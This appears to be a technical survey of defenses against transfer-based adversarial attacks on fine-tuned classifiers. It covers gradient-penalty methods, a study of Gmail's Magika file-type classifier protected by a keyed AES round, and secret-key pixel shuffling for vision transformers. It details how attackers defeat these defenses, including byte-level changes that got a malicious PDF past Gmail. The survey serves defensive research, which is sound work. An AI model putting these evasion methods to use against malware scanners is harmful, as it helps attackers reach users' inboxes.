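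On ImageNet, the same procedure reduced the relative fooling rate only from 1.00 to 0.91, and accuracy fell from 76 to 73 percent. P-RGF still succeeded on 97 percent of images, with an average of 240 queries. A newly trained ImageNet surrogate had a rate of 0.74, so the unpaired model remained the better choice for an attacker. Results were similar for pruned models, from which the defender removes many connections, with rates of 0.46 on CIFAR-10 and 0.94 at best on ImageNet.

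Hong and colleagues suggest that a higher learning rate or longer training could improve the ImageNet results. When they fine-tuned a full-size ImageNet model for 25 epochs, the one-step rate fell to 0.48, but the ten-step rate fell only to about 0.9. The pattern was similar on CIFAR-10 at a weight of 10. This suggests that changing the gradient at the original image is considerably easier than changing it throughout the region an attacker can reach.

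### What carries over to a private derivative

The owner of a derivative cannot alter the base, which is already public, and has to change the direction of the private model's gradient instead. The same penalty works because cosine similarity is symmetric. The owner would freeze the base and add the penalty to the derivative's fine-tuning loss, preferably using the absolute value of the cosine similarity.

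Hong and colleagues required the server model to stay exactly as it was, and only the on-device version lost accuracy. A derivative's owner would instead lose accuracy in the product itself. Cosine similarity also ignores a gradient's length, so the penalty does not push the derivative's gradient to shrink, and a white-box attack should remain about as effective as before.

It is also hard to decide which of the base's gradients to avoid. Hong and colleagues' two models assign the same labels, so each has an obvious loss to differentiate. With a base such as CLIP's image encoder, an attacker can disturb the features at any layer, and each attack follows a different input gradient. A fine-tuned model's gradient may be perpendicular to one of these but still similar to another, so the owner would have to penalize similarity to several at once or guess which one the attacker will use.

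The attacker can also make a better surrogate by fine-tuning the base, with or without the same penalty. It is hard to predict how well a surrogate trained the same way as the target would work. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so there are 3,071 mutually perpendicular directions at right angles to the base's gradient, and the two models' gradients could in principle point in quite different ones. But both models start from the same weights and learn the same task, which probably limits how much their gradients differ. Surrogates trained with Base-AFT recovered much of the attack's effect on speech recognizers, and *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) found that an attacker can increase transfer by training several substitutes with the unpairing loss.

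The closest test of this reversed arrangement is the PubDef paper's adaptation of TRS to fixed public models, which had much lower clean and robust accuracy than PubDef. The target was not fine-tuned from any of those public models, so the results might differ for a model that was.

### The origin of the idea in ensembles

Gradient penalties were first a way to train ensembles, groups of models that classify an input together. An attacker has to fool several members at once, which should be harder if the changes that fool one member don't fool the others. Kariyappa and Qureshi (2019), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Ensembles with Diversity Training*, added a term called the gradient alignment loss, or GAL, to the members' average classification loss:

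GAL = log(sum over all pairs of members of exp(cosine similarity of their input gradients))

The exponential gives the most similar pairs the most influence, so the term approximates the highest similarity in the group. Kariyappa and Qureshi describe a cosine of −1 as ideal for two models. That makes more sense for an ensemble than for a base and its derivative. If two members of an ensemble have opposed gradients, a change that raises one member's loss lowers the other's, and reversing the change only switches which loss rises. But someone attacking a derivative doesn't care what happens to the base. Larger ensembles also can't get close to −1. Among five gradients, for example, the average pairwise similarity can't be lower than −0.25.

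Kariyappa and Qureshi's ensemble of five small CIFAR-10 networks was 50.0 percent accurate under the most damaging of five transferred attacks, with pixel changes of at most 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1. An ordinary ensemble scored 8.6 percent, though its clean accuracy was higher, at 88.9 percent compared with 84.0. They also trained an ensemble on adversarial examples from a fixed, already trained model, which is essentially PubDef's approach. It did better than the gradient penalty on both measures, with 87.9 percent clean accuracy and 65.9 percent under attack. Combining the two methods raised accuracy under attack to 71.3 percent but lowered clean accuracy to 84.7. All the attacks came from separately trained ensembles of the same architecture, and they do not describe training any of these surrogates with the gradient penalty.

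The GAL experiments also showed that the penalty works poorly with ReLU, an activation function used in many networks. ReLU outputs zero for negative inputs, which puts many zeros in the gradient and stops the penalty from adjusting the weights effectively. Kariyappa and Qureshi switched to a variant without flat regions. A derivative's owner can't change the activation function as easily, because the derivative inherits it from the base. However, Hong and colleagues did get the penalty to work on an ordinary ResNet, which uses ReLU.

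*DVERGE* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) argued that gradient similarity is a poor proxy for shared weaknesses and used a feature-based measure instead. The method takes two training images, for example a cat and a truck. It alters the truck image slightly until one member of the ensemble computes nearly the same features for it as for the cat, then trains the other members to label the altered image as a truck. The members take turns, so each learns to ignore the changes that fool the rest. Yang and colleagues distinguish this from moving a single model away from fixed, already trained ones. The owner of a derivative model can only do the latter.

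### Why dissimilar gradients are not enough

A gradient describes a model only at one point. A staircase and a ramp can climb the same hill, although nearly every point on the staircase is flat. In the same way, two models can have perpendicular gradients almost everywhere and still make their mistakes in nearly the same places. *TRS* (2021) puts this into a theorem that bounds how often an attack can transfer. For attacks that aim at a particular wrong label and limit the total size of the change, the bound is

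probability of transfer ≤ L / (m − e × B × (1 + √((1 + s) / 2)) − β × e²)

L is the sum of the two models' average losses on unaltered inputs, and m is the lowest loss that either model has on such an input for the attacker's chosen label. e is the limit on the change to the input. B is the greatest length of either model's input gradient, and s is the highest cosine similarity between the two gradients at any input. β, the roughness, is the fastest rate at which either gradient changes with the input. The bound holds only when the denominator is positive.

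Suppose L is 0.2, m is 3 and e is 0.5.

| Gradients | s | B | β | Highest possible transfer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aligned | 1 | 2 | 0 | 20% |
| Perpendicular | 0 | 2 | 0 | 15% |
| Perpendicular, rough | 0 | 2 | 2 | 25% |
| Aligned, half the length | 1 | 1 | 0 | 10% |

Making the gradients perpendicular lowers the upper bound from 20 to 15 percent, but a moderate amount of roughness raises it by more than that. Halving the gradients' length while keeping them fully aligned lowers the bound to 10 percent. A second theorem gives a lower bound that rises as the gradients become more similar. The two bounds move closer together as the models become smoother, so gradient similarity predicts transfer best for smooth models.

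The upper bound applies only loosely to a derivative, because B and β have to cover both models and the owner can't lower either value for the base. Also, under the theorem, an attack transfers only if it fools both models, so the bound doesn't cover an attacker who reverses the change and fools only the derivative.

TRS, the training method based on these results, penalizes the absolute value of the cosine similarity, because opposed gradients would make two members' predictions conflict. It also penalizes gradient length at the worst point it can find near each training image. The table shows the accuracy of CIFAR-10 ensembles under white-box attacks. AdaBoost is a standard ensemble method with no defense against adversarial examples, and ADP is an earlier method that trains the members to differ in which wrong answers they rate most likely.

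| Training method | One-step attack, limit 0.02 | 50-step attack, limit 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| AdaBoost | 28.2% | 2.1% |
| ADP | 58.8% | 9.0% |
| GAL | 19.2% | 8.3% |
| DVERGE | 63.8% | 37.1% |
| TRS, similarity penalty only | 56.1% | 0.0% |
| TRS, with gradient length penalized only at the training image | 35.8% | 15.7% |
| TRS, complete | 44.2% | 50.5% |

An ensemble trained with the similarity penalty alone did better than full TRS under the one-step attack, but the 50-step attack reduced its accuracy to zero with half the limit. A defender who tested only the one-step attack would have chosen the wrong method. Penalizing gradient length around each image, not only at the image itself, raised accuracy under the 50-step attack from 15.7 to 50.5 percent.

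These results also weaken the case for the earlier diversity methods. Running the attacks for more steps reduced the accuracy of ADP and GAL much further, while DVERGE and TRS held up. Yang and colleagues had already described ensembles trained with ADP and GAL as "highly non-robust". The attacks in the table are standard and can be run without studying the defense, so an attack designed against ADP or GAL would probably do at least as well. TRS reached only about 50 percent accuracy with a perturbation limit of less than 3/255, and most of its advantage over the similarity penalty came from shrinking and smoothing the gradients.

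### Work since 2025

Researchers still use these penalties in ensembles. *Two is Better than One* (2025) builds ensembles of compact models and tests four objectives, including GAL and DVERGE. With ResNet-18, each reported score varied by less than two points across the four.

Other recent work moves away from penalizing gradients. *Tuning for Two Adversaries* (2025) defines smoothness and gradient similarity nearly as TRS does, but tries to improve robustness by adjusting ordinary training settings, such as the learning rate and weight decay. *Toward Reliable Machine Unlearning* (2025) describes the link between aligned gradients and shared adversarial examples as a hypothesis, and lists adversarial training against public models among the newer methods.

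For models fine-tuned from a public base, TransferBreaker is the closest recent alternative to a gradient penalty. The penalty pushes the two models' gradients apart at each training example to make input changes that fool both models rarer. With HybridGrad, Nafez and colleagues instead train the fine-tuned model to resist such changes, so its gradients don't need to differ from the base model's.

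## A production malware detector with a published component

Gmail scans attachments for malware partly with Magika, a small neural network that identifies file types. Google released Magika as open source in early 2024. In *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System*, published in October 2025, Milad Nasr and colleagues at Google and Google DeepMind showed that attacks crafted on the public copy also worked on Gmail. They then tried six ways of making Gmail's copy differ from the public one. They tested one of these, similarity unpairing, against an attacker who used its penalty to train surrogate models.

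When the researchers reported the attack, Gmail was using exactly the Magika weights that anyone could download, so an attack on the public model was a white-box attack on Gmail's model. Because Gmail's model was not fine-tuned from the public one, any separation between them had to come from the defense.

### How a wrong file type weakens the scan

Thorough malware scanners are too slow to run on every attachment, so Gmail scans in stages. A fast scanner first looks for signs of known malware. File-type classifiers, including Magika, then route the file to a specialized scanner. A PDF, for example, goes to a scanner for PDF malware.

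If Magika mistakes a PDF for something else, Gmail may send it to a scanner that is poor at finding PDF malware. The attacker then doesn't have to fool the PDF scanner, which is usually the hard part. Some security researchers have argued that real attackers rarely compute gradients because simpler tricks are enough. Nasr and colleagues present Gmail as a case where computing gradients is the easier method.

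Gmail had good reasons to adopt Magika. In *Magika* (2024), Fratantonio, Invernizzi and colleagues reported that the model averaged 99 percent on a measure that counts both missed and false identifications. They estimated that each day it sent Microsoft Office malware scanners several million files that older methods would not have sent. They also warned that attackers could use the public model to find small changes to files that would mislead it. Gmail kept its older classifiers but came to rely on Magika for the file types that it identified better.

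With Gmail's permission, Nasr and colleagues sent an altered malicious PDF to their own account, and Gmail delivered it. The file had to get past both Magika and Gmail's other file-type checks. They had also chosen a PDF that popular antivirus programs did not detect. The demonstration shows that the pipeline can fail this way, but not how often. The success rates in the rest of the study measure only how often Magika was fooled, not how often malware reached an inbox.

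### Attacks measured in changed bytes

Most attacks on images and speech change nearly every input value by a small amount. Nasr and colleagues instead limited how many bytes could change and let each changed byte take any value. Magika reads only 1,536 bytes of a file, regardless of its size.

The researchers used 1,130 files, ten of each of the 113 types that Magika recognized at the time. When the altered files did not have to remain usable, changing five bytes made Magika misclassify the file about 90 percent of the time. Because an attacker needs a working file, the researchers repeated the white-box attack on seven common formats, changing only bytes that did not affect how the file worked. With thirteen bytes changed, the attack succeeded 90 percent of the time, and with more changes it always succeeded.

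Thirteen bytes are less than 1 percent of what Magika reads. The count is useful for comparing defenses but is a poor measure of the attacker's effort. Malware only has to run, so changes to it don't have to be inconspicuous the way changes to a photograph do when it has to look normal to a person. Nasr and colleagues acknowledge that a motivated attacker could change more bytes.

### Differences an attacker can average away

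For the defenses, the researchers assumed that the attacker knew the architecture, the training code and the defense itself. The attacker could also train any number of surrogates and collect similar training data, for which the researchers gathered 20 million files. The attacker lacked only the private model's weights, its exact training data and any deliberate secret.

The simplest defense is to retrain the private model with a different random seed and not release the new weights. With ten bytes changed, attacks crafted on one surrogate succeeded only 35 percent of the time, versus at least 90 percent for the white-box attack. But when the attacker trained more surrogates with different seeds and looked for changes that fooled all of them, the success rate came close to that of the white-box attack.

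Extra surrogates help because averaging their gradients cancels much of what is peculiar to each surrogate and keeps what the models share. Suppose the attacker may change only one of three input values. Surrogate A's input gradient is (4, 3, 0), surrogate B's is (0, 3, 4), and the private model's is (1, 3, 1). Using A alone, the attacker would increase the first value, and the private model's loss would rise by about 1 for each unit of change. Using the average of A and B, which is (2, 3, 2), the attacker would increase the second value, and the loss would rise by about 3 for each unit.

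The gain was much larger than the one Nafez and colleagues got from combining checkpoints of a single surrogate, probably in part because these surrogates were trained independently. But the two tasks are too different to compare directly.

Changing the private model's architecture gave similar results. A single surrogate with a different architecture was noticeably less useful to the attacker. A group of surrogates whose layers varied in number and size worked better. Nasr and colleagues say that using such a group would still not guarantee success against a defender with a lot of computing power.

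The researchers also changed which parts of a file the private model reads. Magika normally takes 512 bytes from each of three places. The private version took the same total from slightly different places, in different proportions, and the defender kept those settings secret. This made a single surrogate much less effective, and the private model lost little accuracy. But the places could shift by only a few hundred bytes, so an attacker could guess many possible settings and train surrogates with them. The researchers trained up to 4,096 surrogates and raised the attack's success rate above 90 percent. An attacker who first used the private model's answers to narrow down the settings needed less computation.

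Few attackers could train thousands of surrogates. Fratantonio and colleagues report that training Magika once took about a week, so training thousands of surrogates would require a great deal of hardware or a method that uses much less compute. A secret choice of bytes might be a reasonable obstacle for an attacker with fewer resources. It is still a weak secret, because there are too few plausible settings and models trained with nearby settings are too similar.

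### Training on attacks from the public Magika

The fourth defense was to adversarially train a second, private model on examples crafted using the public one. PubDef and Base-AFT use the same approach, but their examples contain small changes to pixels or sound rather than changed bytes.

Adversarial training worked as long as the attacker changed no more bytes than the defender had trained for. Beyond that number, attacks soon succeeded nearly every time. Training for more changed bytes also made the model less accurate on unaltered files. Accuracy was 99 percent without adversarial training, 97 percent when the training examples had up to 10 changed bytes, and below 90 percent with up to 15.

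A loss of two points is serious for a service that scans hundreds of billions of files a week. If the loss were the same on Gmail's attachments, Magika would make several billion more mistakes each week. The real number could be quite different, because the test set has equal numbers of common and rare file types. Nasr and colleagues expected that an attacker could also copy the training and did not pursue this defense further.

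### Similarity unpairing against an attacker who copies it

The researchers then fine-tuned the published model for ten epochs with Hong and colleagues' gradient penalty, similarity unpairing. The model's accuracy hardly changed.

An attacker who used only the published model did worse than before, as in Hong and colleagues' experiments. Nasr and colleagues then assumed the attacker knew about the penalty. This attacker fine-tuned the published model several times with the same unpairing loss to produce different surrogates, then crafted examples against all of them.

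The adaptation removed much of the protection. As the number of unpaired surrogates grew, the number of changed bytes needed for a 90 percent success rate fell sharply. Nasr and colleagues conclude that unpairing helps somewhat in limited settings, but that an attacker with enough resources can probably get around it by training more models.

The defender's penalty is meant to make models different, but it can still produce useful surrogates because it does not stop further fine-tuning from moving a surrogate's gradient back toward the private model's. Each surrogate may also differ from the private model in its own way, in which case combining the surrogates would cancel some of the differences, as it did with random seeds.

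The attacker in this test gained from both copying the penalty and having more surrogates, and the reported result does not show how much each contributed. Copying the penalty may not be necessary. An attacker who trained ordinary surrogates from scratch would be in much the same position as one facing a private model with a new random seed. In that case, a large enough set of surrogates was nearly as good as the private weights.

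People had already downloaded the original Magika, which had the same weights as the model in Gmail. Publishing an unpaired version would not have withdrawn those copies, so Google would also have had to replace the model in Gmail.

### The deployed defense

Google deployed a defense that transforms a file's bytes with a secret key before passing them to the private model. The transformation comes from the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES), a cipher in wide use since 2001. AES processes 16-byte blocks in a series of rounds. Each round substitutes the bytes, rearranges them, mixes them together and combines them with bytes derived from the key.

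The defender divides Magika's 1,536 input bytes into 96 blocks and applies one round to each. The defender then trains the private model on the transformed bytes and applies the same transformation, with the same key, to every new file.

Full AES has at least ten rounds, and its output looks random, so a model would have very little to learn from. In a standard AES round, a change to one byte affects four bytes of the block, and a second round spreads the change to all 16. After one round, enough of the original pattern remains for a model trained with the same key to recognize file types. The defense also transforms each block separately. Nasr and colleagues tried a version that links each block to the one before it, but this reduced accuracy too much.

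Even the shortest AES key has 128 bits, which allows more than 10^38 possibilities, so an attacker cannot try them all, as they could with the secret choice of bytes. But an attacker might not need the key if models trained with different keys shared the same weaknesses. To check this, the researchers trained 512 surrogates with different keys and seeds and looked for changes that fooled all of them. The table compares the result with their earlier ones.

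| Attack | Bytes changed | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| White-box, altered files need not work | 5 | about 90% |
| White-box, seven formats that still work | 13 | 90% |
| One surrogate, private model has a new seed | 10 | 35% |
| Well-resourced attacker, private model has a secret key | 50 | 20% |

The attack on a model with a new seed is a fairer comparison for the last row than the white-box attacks are, because an attacker with the key and weights could still defeat the deployed model. Extra surrogates brought the new-seed attack's success rate near the white-box level, but against the deployed model, an attack with 512 surrogates succeeded only 20 percent of the time and changed far more bytes.

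Nasr and colleagues suggest that some of that 20 percent are ordinary classification errors rather than adversarial transfer. Changing many bytes at random can also mislead the protected model. This fits a defense that hides which changes would do the most harm but does not make the model less sensitive to them. The defense may even make the model more sensitive, since changing one byte of the file alters several of the values the model reads.

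An attacker cannot fully copy this defense, unlike similarity unpairing or Base-AFT, and the surrogates are much less useful without the key. The researchers released the defense's code, so its security does not depend on keeping the method secret, in line with Kerckhoffs's principle.

A single round of AES would encrypt a message very weakly, because someone who saw a few blocks before and after encryption could work out the key. An attacker on Gmail does not see the transformed blocks, but if those blocks leaked, the attacker could probably soon work out the key.

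One round of the defense adds less than a microsecond per file to the model's running time, and even three rounds add well under a millisecond. By comparison, Fratantonio and colleagues measured about 5.8 milliseconds per file for the original Magika when it processed many files on one processor. The larger drawbacks are having to train a separate private model and losing some accuracy. Nasr and colleagues say one round does not heavily affect accuracy, but more rounds reduce it significantly.

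### What the key does not cover

Nasr and colleagues conclude that access to the open-source model gives an attacker no advantage against a defense like this one. That goes somewhat further than their evidence. Their main test used 512 surrogates, each with its own key, and they concede that attacks from unrelated models might still transfer.

Query attacks are probably a larger concern than transfer attacks. The researchers found that searching for changes by querying the protected model worked better than transferring changes found on surrogates, and they acknowledge that an attacker with enough queries could evade it. Anyone can query the model by sending email through Gmail, though Google can limit and monitor suspicious use. Changing the key might make what an attacker had learned useless, but Google would have to retrain the model each time.

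Google has said little about the defense since. Its publication page for the study repeats that Gmail uses the defense. Google's *Announcing Magika 1.0* (November 2025) describes software rewritten in Rust and a public model that recognizes more than 200 file types, but does not mention adversarial attacks. The project page, Google's *Magika*, still lists Gmail, Google Drive and Safe Browsing among the services that use the classifier, but does not mention the key. The evidence that the defense works therefore comes from the people who designed it, several of whom also helped build Magika.

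It is also unclear how well the method would work on other kinds of data. Nasr and colleagues suspect that it works because file types have very different byte patterns, which a model can still tell apart after some scrambling. Photographs of two dog breeds differ much more subtly, so image classifiers that use secret-key transformations are a harder test of the idea.

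## Secret-key pixel shuffling on a public vision transformer

MaungMaung, Echizen and Kiya (2023), in *Efficient Key-Based Adversarial Defense for ImageNet by Using Pre-trained Model*, used a secret key to shuffle the pixels within small blocks of photographs, then fine-tuned a public vision transformer on the shuffled images. In the best case, clean accuracy fell by less than two points and attacks crafted on the public model did little damage. But a more efficient way of fine-tuning removed most of the protection, and in other experiments, attackers who had the model's weights or could query it defeated the same kind of defense.

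### How the shuffle works

1. The defender divides an image into square blocks, for example 4 pixels wide. Each pixel has a red, a green and a blue value, so a block holds 48 values.
2. The secret key generates a random order of the numbers from 1 to 48.
3. The defender rearranges the values of every block into that order, using the same order for all blocks and all images.
4. The defender fine-tunes the public model on the shuffled training images, with their usual labels.
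5. When a user submits an image, the system shuffles it with the same key before classifying it.

Suppose a block has four grayscale pixels with the values (10, 20, 30, 40), and the key gives the order (3, 1, 4, 2). The shuffled block takes the third value first, then the first, the fourth and the second, which gives (30, 10, 40, 20). If an attacker adds (1, 1, −1, −1) to the original block, brightening the first two pixels and darkening the last two, the network receives that change as the alternating pattern (−1, 1, −1, 1).

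The blocks stay in place, so the picture keeps its overall layout. An earlier keyed defense shuffled pixels across the whole image, which destroys the layout. *Encryption Inspired Adversarial Defense for Visual Classification* (2020) introduced the block-wise version, and AprilPyone and Kiya (2020), in *Block-wise Image Transformation with Secret Key for Adversarially Robust Defense*, compared the two on CIFAR-10. Clean accuracy was 65.16 percent with the whole-image shuffle and 91.84 percent with blocks 4 pixels wide, compared with 95.45 percent for an undefended network. Larger blocks reduced accuracy further, to 76.22 percent at a width of 16 pixels.

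### The claim to satisfy Kerckhoffs's principle

MaungMaung and colleagues present keyed defenses as an application of Kerckhoffs's principle, because only the key has to stay secret. Their attacker knows the method, the architecture, the public base and the training data. There are also far too many keys to try. With blocks 4 pixels wide, 48 values can take about 10^61 different orders. (With blocks 2 pixels wide there are only about 479 million, which is within reach of a search.)

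However, their attacker does not have the derivative's weights. A strict reading of the principle would require assuming that the attacker has them, since they are not the key. In AprilPyone and Kiya's earlier threat model, the attacker could steal the weights, so the 2023 test is easier for the defender.

The shuffle is also much weaker than a cipher. *An Overview of Compressible and Learnable Image Transformation with Secret Key*, by the designers of these methods (Kiya, MaungMaung and colleagues, 2022), distinguishes full encryption such as AES from "perceptual" encryption, which gives up some security so that models can still learn from the result. Someone who saw a single photograph before and after shuffling could probably recover the order. A 224×224-pixel photograph has 3,136 blocks of 4×4 pixels, and comparing how the values vary from block to block would show where each position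 went.

### The ImageNet test

MaungMaung and colleagues fine-tuned ViT-B/16, a public vision transformer, to classify ImageNet photographs into 1,000 classes. They tested it on 50,000 images with AutoAttack and changes of at most 4/255. The plain model's accuracy was 85.10 percent on clean images and 0 percent under attack.

Each keyed model was tested against the base-surrogate attack and a second attack, in which the attacker guessed a key, fine-tuned the public model on images shuffled with that key, and crafted adversarial examples on the result. This second surrogate is trained the same way as the target model, except for the key. The table gives accuracy in percent. LoRA is the fine-tuning method that takes less compute.

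| Fine-tuning | Block width | Clean | Attacked from the base | Attacked from a guessed-key surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 4 | 83.40 | 78.76 | 81.45 |
| Full | 8 | 82.62 | 78.84 | 80.68 |
| Full | 16 | 82.02 | 78.69 | 79.58 |
| LoRA | 4 | 81.12 | 78.44 | 51.56 |
| LoRA | 8 | 79.94 | 78.69 | 7.62 |
| LoRA | 16 | 79.71 | 78.96 | 0.73 |

Against the fully fine-tuned models, the guessed-key surrogate was slightly less effective for the attacker than the base model. With TransferBreaker, the surrogate was much more effective than the base because the attacker could copy everything that separated the derivative from it, but here the attacker cannot copy the key. A likely explanation is that fine-tuning moves each model away from the base in a direction that depends on its key, so the surrogate and the derivative end up farther from each other than either is from the base.

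That is how a good key should work, but knowing the method doesn't leave the attacker worse off. The attacker can still download the base model and use whichever surrogate does more damage, so the defense should be judged by the lower figure, 78.76 percent for block width 4.

Even that figure is probably too favorable. AutoAttack tests whether the model it is run on can be fooled, and its examples don't necessarily transfer well to other models. In *Hindering Adversarial Attacks with Implicit Neural Representations*, Rusu, Calian and colleagues (2022) tested another keyed defense, which had a clean accuracy of 93.08 percent on CIFAR-10. AutoAttack examples crafted on one surrogate with a guessed key lowered accuracy only to 93.05 percent. Accuracy fell to 75.64 percent when they used ten such surrogates and four kinds of attack, and counted an image as lost if any of the examples succeeded.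 MaungMaung and colleagues tested one attack with one guessed key, so they could have missed a similar weakness.

The paper also reports no result for a model fully fine-tuned without a key and attacked using the base model. The plain model's 0 percent comes from a white-box attack. Fine-tuning alone would have produced part of the rise from 0 to 78.76 percent, and without that comparison it is hard to know how much the key contributed.

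### Low-rank adaptation and its failure

LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, leaves each of the base's weight matrices frozen and adds the product of two thin matrices to it:

new weights = W + B × A

In ViT-B/16, many of these matrices are 768 by 768, with 589,824 values each. MaungMaung and colleagues used a rank of 16, meaning that B has 16 columns and A has 16 rows, so the two together have only 24,576 values to train. At this rank, the added part can respond to at most 16 independent patterns in the layer's input.

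MaungMaung and colleagues applied LoRA to the model's first layer and to parts of its attention layers. This left 1.38 million parameters to train instead of 86.57 million. Training took about 20 hours on one A100 graphics card, compared with 15 hours on four cards for full fine-tuning, so LoRA needed about a third of the computation.

The LoRA models were about as robust as the fully fine-tuned ones against the base-surrogate attack. The guessed-key surrogate reduced the LoRA models' accuracy to 51.56 percent with block width 4, 7.62 percent with 8 and 0.73 percent with 16, the last of which is close to what a white-box attack would achieve. LoRA with block width 16 had the highest accuracy of all six models under the base-surrogate attack, so a defender who ran only that attack would have picked the worst model.

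The failure is especially awkward because MaungMaung and colleagues wanted to give every phone or car its own model and key, so that an attacker who extracted the model from one device could not attack the others. Training so many models is practical only if each takes little compute. But an extracted model, with its key, is the kind of surrogate that defeated the LoRA models, so one compromised device could expose all of them.

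MaungMaung and colleagues suspect that LoRA's version of the first layer does not fully capture the shuffle, but they leave the question to future work. That layer's structure supports their suspicion and raises a doubt about the fully fine-tuned models.

### A first layer that can undo the shuffle

A vision transformer first cuts the image into patches, which are 16 pixels wide in ViT-B/16. It then multiplies the 768 values of each patch by one weight matrix, called the patch embedding, and the rest of the network receives only the results. The argument below follows from this architecture, not from experiments.

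Suppose one row of the patch embedding has the weights (1, 2, 0, −1) for the four gray pixels of the earlier example. On the original block (10, 20, 30, 40), it gives 10 + 40 + 0 − 40 = 10. Rearranging the weights with the same key gives (0, 1, −1, 2). On the shuffled block (30, 10, 40, 20), the new row gives 0 + 10 − 40 + 40 = 10. Under the attack, both versions give 14, so the shuffle makes no difference to the output in either case.

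The same holds for the whole layer. Write p for a patch, S for the matrix that shuffles it and W for the patch embedding. Transposing a shuffle matrix gives the matrix that undoes the shuffle, so if the new patch embedding is W × Sᵀ,

(W × Sᵀ) × (S × p) = W × p

The result is exact for every patch of every image. It holds for all three block widths because blocks of 4, 8 or 16 pixels fit evenly inside a patch. A keyed model with this patch embedding and the base's other weights would classify every image as the base does and have the same input gradient, so the base-surrogate attack would work as well on it as on the base itself.

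Training with the key therefore makes the derived model likely, but not guaranteed, to compute a different function from the base model. The fully fine-tuned models evidently did not undo the shuffle exactly, or the attack from the base model would have done far more damage.

In a related experiment, training fell short of the exact solution. *Hindering Adversarial Attacks with Multiple Encrypted Patch Embeddings* (MaungMaung, Echizen and Kiya, 2023) trained only the patch embedding and final classifier of a public ConvMixer model, for one pass through ImageNet, with blocks the same size as the patches. Rearranging the public patch embedding would have restored the plain model's 80.15 percent clean accuracy, but training reached only 71.98 percent. Accuracy was 64.74 percent under the attack built on the base model and 70.65 percent under the attack built on a surrogate with a guessed key.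 Some of the protection may come from the same shortfall that lowers clean accuracy. If so, a defender who trained longer to recover the accuracy could bring the model closer to the base and make it easier to attack.

The LoRA models could not have undone the shuffle exactly, because that requires changing the patch embedding by W × Sᵀ − W. Assuming W has full rank, this change has a rank of about 700 or more for a typical random key at all three block widths, and LoRA allowed only rank 16. But a rank-16 change may be enough to recover the coarse content of a patch, such as its average color and the direction in which it brightens. If so, every LoRA model would pass roughly the same coarse content to layers that are still mostly unchanged from the base model, whatever its key, and attacks on one would transfer to the others. This would also explain why the attack from the base model failed,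 since it could rely on fine detail that the LoRA models no longer used. No one seems to have tested this explanation, but it would fit the steep loss of robustness with larger blocks, where less of the picture is usable unless the first layer undoes at least part of the shuffle.

### Attackers who have the weights

AprilPyone and Kiya tested several attacks on their earlier CIFAR-10 models. One attacker tried random keys, with up to 20,000 queries. Another had the model's weights, started with a random order, and repeatedly tried swapping two positions, keeping the swaps that made the model more accurate. A third averaged the gradients from 30 different keys, and a fourth trained a surrogate model with their own key. With pixel shuffling and blocks of width 4, none of these attacks succeeded on more than about 5 percent of images.

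They also tested two other keyed transformations. One inverts half of the values in each block, turning light into dark, and the key determines which half. Swapping positions worked well against this version, and the resulting attack succeeded on 77.76 percent of images. The other encrypts half of the values with a cipher and resisted the search about as well as pixel shuffling did.

Rusu and colleagues defeated pixel shuffling without searching for the key. Their attacker steals the classifier's weights, puts a new layer where the secret shuffle would be, and trains that layer on ordinary labeled images until the frozen classifier classifies them correctly. A shuffle is linear, so a single linear layer can replace it. The attacker then has a working model and can compute gradients through it. On CIFAR-10, the attack reduced the shuffled model's accuracy from about 97 percent to 0.

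Searching for the key by trying swaps one at a time means going through a huge set of separate possibilities, most of which don't help the attacker decide what to try next. Training a layer instead adjusts all of its weights a little at a time, following a gradient at every step, so the size of the key space gave no protection against it.

A vision transformer whose patch embedding undid the pixel shuffle would be even easier to break. That embedding would have the same columns as the public model's, in a different order, so an attacker with both could recover the key by matching columns.

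MaungMaung and colleagues accept that adaptive attacks can bypass the earlier defense. In their ConvMixer experiments, they list 10.06 percent robust accuracy for an ImageNet model that uses it, and note that they tested the model under that defense's own threat model, where the attacker has the weights. Their newer defense rules out Rusu and colleagues' attack by assuming that the defender can keep the patch embedding and the classifier secret, as well as the short key.

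### A transformation that is harder to imitate

Rusu and colleagues also proposed their own keyed defense, LINAC. For each image, LINAC trains a small neural network to output the color at any pixel position. The key sets this network's initial weights and the order in which the pixels are used for training. After 320 training steps, LINAC discards the network's output and passes the classifier 256 values per pixel from one of the network's middle layers. No linear layer can exactly reproduce how these values depend on the image and the key.

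The classifier performed poorly with a wrong key. Rusu and colleagues tried 100,000 random keys, and accuracy averaged about 30 percent, with a maximum of 57 percent. The bypass attack was less effective than it had been against shuffling, but it was still the most damaging attack they found. It reduced accuracy to 35.32 percent with changes of at most 8/255 per pixel, and to 61.23 percent when the limit applied to the total size of the change. The new layer and the stolen classifier together classified 95.35 percent of unaltered images correctly, more than the defended system did, but had no robustness to attack. The classifier was therefore as vulnerable as any other, and the remaining protection came from the difficulty of imitating the transformation.

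The attacker could do nearly as much without the weights. Examples crafted on a single public model with no key, adversarially trained to resist changes of limited total size, reduced accuracy to 39.20 percent. Examples crafted on ten surrogates that copied the defense with wrongly guessed keys reduced it only to 75.64 percent. MaungMaung and colleagues did not try an adversarially trained surrogate against their vision transformers.

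LINAC roughly doubles the computation per image, and the experiments cover only small images. Rusu and colleagues say they do not claim the defended classifier is robust.

### Queries do not need the key

A deployed system applies the secret shuffle to every input, so anyone who can query it benefits from the key without knowing what it is. The defense's designers recognized this early, and *Ensemble of Models Trained by Key-based Transformed Images for Adversarially Robust Defense* (2020) proposed having several keyed models vote. However, a fixed group of models proved little better than a single model.

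*A Random Ensemble of Encrypted Vision Transformers for Adversarially Robust Defense* (Iijima, Shiota and Kiya, 2024) measured the problem on CIFAR-10, using vision transformers fine-tuned from a public base model and image changes of up to 8/255. Square, in the table, is the query attack that also defeated PubDef.

| Model | Clean | Gradient attack without the key | Square |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 99.03% | 0.00% | 0.85% |
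| One keyed model | 97.69% | 93.78% | 0.43% |
| Four keyed models, averaged | 98.27% | 98.24% | 1.54% |
| Four keyed models, random selection | 98.20% | 98.22% | 76.50% |

The keyed model is as sensitive to small changes in the input as the undefended one. The key changes the direction of the input gradient to one the attacker does not know, but the attacker can find it by trial and error by querying the model.

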